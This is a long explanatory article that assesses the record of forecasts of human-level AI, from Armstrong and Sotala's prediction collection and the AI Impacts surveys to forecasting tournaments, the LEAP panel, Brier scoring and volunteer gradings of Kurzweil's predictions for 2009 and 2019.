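| 1960 | Failed (1970) | Failed (1990) | Open until 2020 |
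| 1980 | Failed (1990) | Failed (2010) | Open until 2040 |
| 2000 | Failed (2010) | Open until 2030 | Open until 2060 |

The five failed predictions have an average horizon of 18 years, and the four open ones average 52.5 years. No forecaster in the example changed their mind, but a reader who compared these averages might think that forecasters had become more cautious.

Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions resembled the rest, but censoring makes similarities hard to interpret as well as differences. If early forecasters had really named longer horizons than recent ones, removing the early predictions that were still open could have made the two sets look the same. Sharing a horizon with a failed prediction is also only a minor fault. A prediction of "20 years" made in 2010 has the same horizon as one made in 1960 that failed by 1980, but it has until 2030 to come true and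 may have had better reasons behind it. Similar graphs are therefore poor evidence for the paper's suggestion that recent predictions suffer from the same biases as the failed ones, though the suggestion could be true.

Every prediction that comes due before human-level AI arrives will fail. The 15 failures therefore show that 15 predictions were too early, but not what share of forecasters are unreliable, because a forecaster who named the right year would still have been waiting in 2012. The evidence improves as more dates pass. The median of Armstrong's estimates is 2030, so about half of the original 95 predictions will have come due by the end of that year.

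### The cleaned version

A better comparison would group predictions by date and count each opinion once. AI Impacts (2015) published a version that partly does this, with 65 entries instead of 95. It deleted duplicates, summary results of large surveys, predictions made within ten years of another by the same person, and statements that did not seem to be about general AI. It also deleted some entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, where it could not correct the bias, and added some missing predictions. The deleted entries are on the last sheet of the file, most with an explanation.

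AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates. The first is the earliest year from which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The second is the latest year at which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, 2080. Using two dates avoids inventing an arrival date for people who only said when AI would not exist.

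| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single year, original data | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's single year, cleaned data | 2046 | 2030 |
| Less likely than not until | 2067 | 2033 |
| More likely than not from | 2067 | 2037 |

The medians change by at most seven years, so the typical date in the collection depends little on who codes the predictions. The means change by up to 27 years, and AI Impacts considers them fairly meaningless because a few extreme dates affect them so much. For example, one person in 2012 gave the year 3012. In a set of 65 dates with a mean of 2067, that date alone would raise the mean by about 15 years.

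Cleaning the data mostly shows how little of it there is. Of the roughly 1,300 known public predictions, 888 come from one informal online poll and only 65 were made outside surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015).

Those 65 are not very independent of each other. Muehlhauser, who helped commission the original search, later sorted them by the circles their authors belonged to:

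- 5 were by the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 were by a fairly close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Many of them met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed the Singularity.
- 23 came from Alexander Kruel's interviews.
- 29 were by others, according to Muehlhauser's text.

These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The first three add up to 46, which is 71 percent of 65 and consistent with his statement that three categories cover about 70 percent of the forecasts. The 29 should almost certainly be 19.

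Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But he asked them more or less the same questions within about two years, so Muehlhauser finds it tempting to treat the interviews as a survey. The searchers also looked partly within their own community. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI created, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser found several qualifying forecasts that the collection lacks. He suspects that searchers who spent time among machine learning researchers would have found a fairly different set, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in this one.

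### Do people predict AI for the end of their own lives?

One popular theory is that the dates come from wishful thinking. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She plotted the years they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. Brooks, her colleague, recalled that the years matched for all of them, but Maes did not keep the data.

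Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned this into a law in 2007 and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point* states that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that in half the cases it would come before the predictor died, assuming that everyone lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because a 45-year-old who lives to 100 has 55 years left, and the median horizon in AI Impacts' data is only 30 years. Most people of that age would predict AI within their lifetime even if they never thought about dying.

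Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI at the end of their lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years on Armstrong and Sotala's graph, about 17 percent would have fallen in that ten-year band, so the excess is two or three predictions.

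Another test of the law uses the predictors' ages. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older predictors would name much shorter horizons. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and horizon, which is practically zero. This is fairly good evidence against the law for human-level AI, and the misread column does not affect it. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save a person's life more directly. It also suggests checking for wishful thinking by seeing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

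### Is AI always 20 years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala described a motive predictors might have for repeatedly choosing dates like this. Someone who predicts AI in 15 to 25 years gets credit for working on something relevant, but nobody can prove the prediction wrong during that person's current career.

Their data do have a peak in about the right place. Combining the two mislabeled groups avoids the labeling error, and 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) fall 16 to 25 years ahead. If the predictions were spread evenly over fifty years, any ten-year band would hold 20 percent. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fall outside the band, and any distribution with one peak has some decade that holds more predictions than the others. The peak is also flatter in Armstrong's new count, where the same 36 percent are spread over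 a wider band, from 10 to 25 years ahead. He still saw a clear tendency toward that band in every group except "others."

A peak at 20 years doesn't show that human-level AI is "always" 20 years away. Most of the predictions date from the two decades before 2012, so the peak could also come from many people believing in roughly the same calendar year, about 2040, as a reader suggested in the 2012 discussion. Another participant objected that predictors very rarely cite each other. The reader replied that they could still influence each other through what they read, and that the way to find out was to wait. If the joke is right, forecasters in 2032 will say 2052. If people believe in a particular year, they will still say about 2040, and the predicted wait will shrink by a year every year.

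AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks for such a trend in the data so far. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon is 0.13. Belief in a fixed year would tend to make the correlation negative, so a positive value slightly favors the joke. The evidence is weak because few of the predictions are old and a handful of very long horizons can dominate a correlation. Predictions from before and after 2000 also look similar. For any number of years ahead, the shares of people in the two groups who expected AI by then differ by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

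The earliest predictions don't fit the joke. All six from before 1980 have horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent. Early published predictions therefore probably had shorter horizons than later ones. AI Impacts found no such optimism in a larger early survey, so the difference may be due to who chose to publish.

Even if forecasters always predicted that human-level AI was the same number of years away, that would not prove they were fooling themselves. Suppose that human-level AI depended on one discovery, with a 3.4 percent chance of happening in any year that it had not happened yet. Since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5, the discovery would always have about an even chance of happening within the next 20 years, until it happened. An honest forecaster would therefore keep saying "20 years" every year until then.

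The collection supports a much weaker claim than the joke. About a third of the people who published predictions between 1950 and 2012 chose a date roughly 20 years away, and the earliest predictions tended to have shorter horizons than later ones. The 95 predictions came from a few social circles and don't show that the pattern had to continue. By early 2026, it fitted the survey median of 2047 but not the earlier dates from prediction markets and some heads of AI laboratories.

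## Surveys and panels that put the same question to many people

Someone chose to publish each of the 95 predictions in the collection. A survey also collects answers from people who would never have published a date, and its organizers record every answer before anyone knows which will turn out wrong. Repeating the survey with the same wording also shows whether opinion has changed.

Surveys can be biased because the organizers choose whom to invite and many of those people don't reply. If people who expect AI early are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and half of the replies give early dates, then only a third of the people invited held that view. The wording of a question can also move the answers by decades.

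### Two early surveys

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels of experts at RAND and elsewhere about the next fifty years. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, respectively. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, in which each expert fills in a questionnaire, receives a summary of everyone's answers, and then answers again, without any face-to-face debate. Experts with unusual opinions may be asked to explain them. The study had four rounds, about two months apart.

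Gordon and Helmer asked for probabilities instead of single dates. In the panel on scientific breakthroughs, each expert divided the chance of an event among several periods, the last of them after 2013. They worked out the year by which each expert gave the event a 50% chance and reported the median of those years across the panel.

The panels were small and not very varied. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those 82, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. A typical panel returned 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

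One item shows how unstable such medians can be. The panel on breakthroughs first gave a median of 2050 for the widespread use of drugs that control personality. Gordon and Helmer then narrowed the item to socially accepted, non-narcotic drugs with specific psychological effects, and the median fell to 2000. A narrower event can't happen before the broader one, so the date should have stayed the same or moved later. Gordon and Helmer were unsure whether the new wording caused the shift, and the panel's membership had also changed between rounds.

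Some of the forecasts are hard to check for the same reasons as Minsky's and Vinge's. The experts agreed that reliable weather forecasts were between 5 and 35 years away, but didn't settle what "reliable" meant. They thought automation could cause serious social upheaval, and almost all accepted that governments would have to regulate it, but the summary gives no date for either. The forecast about war is easier to check. The median chance of another major war was 10 percent within ten years and 25 percent within 25, and no world war had begun by 1989.

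Gordon and Helmer were much more cautious than Simon and Newell had been with their ten-year deadlines. They did not claim that their own forecasts were reliable, and they admitted that a study of this kind could not foresee unexpected breakthroughs.

The earliest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh published the results in a 1973 *Nature* article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The article gives little detail about the method, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

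| When they expected adult human level | Share | End of period | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 | Too early |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Too early |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | None | Not refuted |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.)

Most of these scientists gave later dates than the famous predictions of their time. Simon's deadline was 1980, and *Life* had printed Minsky's supposed forecast of three to eight years two years before the poll, yet nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concluded that they did not seem especially optimistic, since events had not yet refuted almost three-quarters of them. The 50-year deadline has since passed, raising the refuted share from 27 percent to about 59 percent. The poll is good evidence that AI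 scientists in general did not expect human-level AI within a few years, but it is also evidence that most of them expected it too soon. Even if the language models of 2026 count as human-level, the most accurate respondents were the 42 percent who expected to wait more than 50 years.

Michie's article suggests that the caution came from experience with language and robotics. He called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. He also argued that people are so good at moving around and handling objects that they think these tasks are simple until they try to program a robot to do them. The first AI researchers had not yet learned how hard these problems were. According to a historian's account reproduced by Coefficient Giving, most of them thought it would take only a few years to find out how people think.

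### Four waves of one questionnaire

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of each wave. The latest wave ran in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its main results.

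| Wave | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

For the 2023 wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. Earlier waves had used two. The respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to say when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the date in the table comes from those pairs as follows:

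1. Fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. The curve gives respondent *i*'s probability Fᵢ(t) that HLMI will be feasible by year *t*.
2. Average the curves of all *n* respondents: G(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
3. Report the year in which G(t) reaches 50 percent.

The year when the average probability reaches 50 percent may not be any respondent's own forecast, though journalists often call it the median researcher's forecast. If half of the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 95 percent chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 5 percent, the average for 2047 would be 50 percent, even though no respondent gave that figure.

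The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Inviting authors from more venues does not seem to explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. The drop also did not come from a similar change in respondents' forecasts for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later.

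The form of the question affected the answers more than the year of the survey did. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group's 50 percent date for HLMI was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The question's form doesn't explain the fall since 2022, because AI Impacts used both forms in both surveys, and even 34 years is shorter than the combined figure for 2022.

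The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. AI Impacts asked some respondents when full automation of labor would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50 percent date was 2116 in the 2023 wave and 2098 in the 2024 wave, which is 56 years after the 2024 wave's HLMI date of 2042. Respondents were again told to estimate when this would be feasible, even if employers had not replaced anyone. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are not. Some respondents may have imagined adoption despite the instructions. Others may have changed their minds while answering the preceding questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs. Anyone reporting what AI researchers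 expect could therefore cite either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, and should give both.

The usual objection to these surveys is non-response. About 15 percent of the people invited took part in 2023 and about 10 percent in 2024. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not bothered to open the invitation. Grace answers such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress," that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was also the same among respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as in the whole group.

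That last check is convincing for the questions about risk, but Grace did not report it for the dates. Non-response and the choice of venues seem to make the dates slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

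By late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. By that definition, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed and 24.3 percent expected it within two years. The definition is much weaker than HLMI and the sample is small, so the poll can't be used to measure how far opinion has moved since the 2024 wave.

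### The mathematics forecast

AI Impacts also asks about specific milestones. In 2023, about 250 respondents per task estimated when each of 39 tasks would be feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. They gave at least an even chance that several commercially useful tasks would be feasible by 2028, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch or writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. These forecasts can't count as misses until 2028 is over.

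Respondents expected mathematics to take much longer. They forecast that AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years and solve long-standing unsolved problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or by 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the date for such a problem was about 2054 in the 2024 wave. Researchers had moved that date about four years later while moving their date for HLMI five years earlier.

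Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. That was 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the forecast date. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, so it reached the milestone for publishable theorems roughly two decades early.

An event with a 50 percent chance of happening by some date could also happen much earlier, so the size of the error depends on how much probability the respondents gave to the first two years. As a rough guide, if the chance were the same in every year, an even chance by 2054 would imply a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1.75/30), or about 4 percent, by September 2026, so few of the respondents can have expected it by then.

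The forecast also fits badly with the one for HLMI. If machines can do every task better than people by 2042, they should not need 12 more years to solve a mathematics problem. A respondent could defend both dates, because human mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems by the time of the survey, and a machine might be better than all of them and still fail. But different people answered the two questions, so their answers need not agree.

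### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments use questions that can be scored within a few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in short-range tournaments. The organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters held particular views about long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions.

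Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
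| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected in general, which raised the scores on all four. It is therefore safer to treat the table as one large error than as four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, each group's probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

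The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI greatly overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A general reluctance to expect change therefore can't explain why the forecasters underestimated AI.

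Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule.

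### The AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey with questions about the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, published an analysis written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040, so as a group they expected it much sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

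| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
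| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI considered the error on revenue the most striking result. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

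The participants also underestimated the danger. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but overlooked that a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

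This self-selected group of mostly junior AI professionals forecast the benchmarks well. An unrepresentative sample is a poor guide to what a profession thinks, but its members can still know the subject. They also had an advantage over the forecasters in the 2022 tournament because they were predicting only one year ahead.

Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions likewise had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-range risks. Being right about next year's benchmark scores is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster about when human-level AI will arrive.

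### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81 percent and the least optimistic quarter at 30 percent. The Navier–Stokes result, 14 years before the deadline, favors the optimists. But the question asked only about 2040, so their answers don't show whether they expected a result in 2026 or in 2039. The 60 percent is also not directly comparable with the researchers' 2054, because substantial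 assistance was enough here.

Another LEAP forecast soon looked too low. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts of the longest task a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20, 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours that April.

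Superforecasters no longer predicted slower progress than the experts did. They expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters may have learned from the earlier misses, but this doesn't prove it, because a different group was answering a different question.

LEAP's most widely quoted result, as given in *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert gives a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A commenter who checked the full report replied that this summary misreports the answers. The figure may therefore not mean what people take it to mean, and anyone who uses it should first read the exact question that the experts answered.

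### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

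The results of the LEAP questions Todd cites mostly support him. He forecast a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, well above every group's average. Models reached 53 percent a year before that date. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

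Comparisons made this early are biased toward finding that forecasters' dates were too late. If a panel names 2040 for a milestone that arrives in 2026, the error is visible at once. If the milestone will arrive in 2060, nobody can show that the panel's date was too early until 2040 has passed. The 95 predictions have the opposite problem, since only the forecasts that were too early could fail. The Millennium problem is one-sided evidence that favors finding dates too late. A question about a score on a fixed day is fairer because the forecast can be wrong in either direction, and most of the AI questions of that type also came out above the forecast. Forecasters therefore probably did underestimate progress, though a list of milestones reached early will exaggerate by how much.

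Some participants in the AI Digest survey expected job losses and safety fears to push public concern about AI above 5 percent in 2025, about eight times the actual figure. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Predictions of mass unemployment by 2026 were too early, but the panels mostly did not make them.

Forecasts of fast progress also have a mixed record. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Yet the project estimates that events overall have moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Company leaders' forecasts are harder to judge because Todd worked from their public statements, not from answers to a common set of questions. Wladawsky-Berger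 gives their dates for human-level AI as 2026 to 2029, so only the earliest date has nearly passed.

Almost all of these panels' errors so far concern test scores, revenue or a particular feat. Organizers choose such questions because the answers can be scored, and Epoch AI warns against reading too much into those answers. For example, the research problems in RE-Bench have quick feedback and few parallel tasks, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code, so a model can pass the benchmark's human baseline without being able to replace researchers.

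The 2022 tournament included a question on AGI, which is still open. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts put it at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent.

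## Scoring one forecaster's whole record

Surveys show what a group expected, but readers deciding whom to believe also want to know how accurate individual forecasters have been. A few forecasters have published enough dated predictions for others to score all of them, not just the famous ones. The scores depend heavily on who assigns them. For one set of Kurzweil's predictions, the share judged correct ranges from 30 to 86 percent.

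### How to mark a record

- Fix the list of statements before checking any outcomes, and mark all of them or a random sample.
- Use several markers who work separately, and leave out the forecaster, who remembers what he meant and will tend to find it in the words.
- Let markers answer "cannot decide." Without that option they have to turn a vague statement into a hit or a miss.
- Report how far the markers agree. If half call a statement true and half call it false, the average hides a dispute about its meaning.
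- Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as "nothing changes," "the trend continues" or what ordinary people expected at the time.

If the forecaster gave probabilities, markers can calculate a Brier score. For each forecast, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of the squares, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

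| Event | Probability given | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program wins a certain contest | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Driverless taxis reach a certain city | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| A certain company fails | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The score is 0.54/3 = 0.18. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did a little better than that, despite one expensive mistake. The rule also rewards honesty. If a person believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

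*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *q* = *p*.

A bare date can't go into this formula because it has no probability. If "human-level AI by 2045" means 100 percent, a miss scores 1, the worst possible. If it means 50 percent, the forecaster gets 0.25 whatever happens. A date also omits the probabilities for other years. Two people might both name 2045 as their middle estimate, while one gives a 5 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and the other gives 30 percent. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, their scores for the 2030 question would be 0.90 and 0.49, but their dates would look equally wrong.

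When a forecaster states a probability, the error can be measured. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027. After the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, his squared error on that question is (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct," 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. In an earlier count, discussed in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he marked 89 of 108 predictions as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct.

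To get outside opinions, Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, each in a random order. One volunteer marked all 172, and nobody marked fewer than ten. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle, and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Malo Bourgon ran a separate assessment on Youtopia, a site where volunteers collected points for good works, but did not randomize the order of the statements. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) compares the two groups. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked every statement.

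| Markers | Year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" | No such category |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The last row gives shares of the 3,078 separate judgments, although Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* presents them as shares of his predictions. A statement on which the markers disagreed therefore counts partly toward each verdict. For 2009 the nine volunteers made 531 judgments. Giving each marker equal weight, so that the busiest didn't dominate, hardly changed the result.

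Much of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how he interprets his own predictions. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry," and counts this as true because people clip iPods to their sleeves and carry phones in their pockets. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and counts cameras and music players as portable computers. A reader in 1999 who took these words in their ordinary sense would have expected something else.

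He also treats his dates as decades, so he counts a prediction for 2009 as "essentially correct" if it seemed a few years away in 2010. The volunteers allowed two extra years, so his looser deadline can explain their disagreement with him only on predictions that came true after 2011 or not at all.

Scorers also differ in what they count as one prediction. Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions for 2009 and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172 statements. Splitting predictions into separate statements can raise or lower a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One marker scored the first half as a miss and the second as a hit, though hardly anyone would have doubted the second. But if three statements depend on a fourth that failed, the forecaster gets four misses for one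 mistake.

The software engineer and blogger Dan Luu gave Kurzweil 7 percent on a different list, the Wikipedia one that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited for the 86 percent figure. Compound predictions score lower if every part has to be right. If 43 percent of single statements are true and each entry contains three independent ones, 0.43³, or about 8 percent, of entries will be entirely true. This doesn't explain Luu's 7 percent, since the two lists contained different statements, but it shows that 43 and 7 percent need not contradict each other.

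Kurzweil fairly complains that some of his critics judge him on a small selection of his predictions. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the rest. Armstrong's procedure avoids this problem because the volunteers worked from the complete list. They might still not have known about some products that existed. A reader of the 2013 results suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their minds, which would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about wording.

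The 34 markers of the 2019 list agreed fairly well. On the scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of their answers to a statement averaged 0.97, compared with about 1.46 if they had answered at random in the same overall proportions. They agreed completely on five statements, which they all called false. All five are about virtual contact between people, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, so they are closer to one error than to five. The markers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely" at a disadvantage.

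None of these percentages has a baseline. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance because the predictions were often specific, but nobody can say how likely a statement such as "military conflicts between nations are rare" was to come true by chance. It would be better to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other people expected in 1999. One reader remembered reading the book at school and noting which predictions he or she agreed with, and offered to look for the copy. Even that comparison would be a little unfair to Kurzweil, because thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing with it.

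Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true late, which changes his record somewhat. A reader looking back from about 2020 noted that accurate speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for everyday conversation had arrived only in the previous few years. Most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so his score should rise each time someone marks the old list again. Some of the increase will have nothing to do with his reasoning. For example, he predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be online in 2019, and they moved online in 2020 because of a pandemic.

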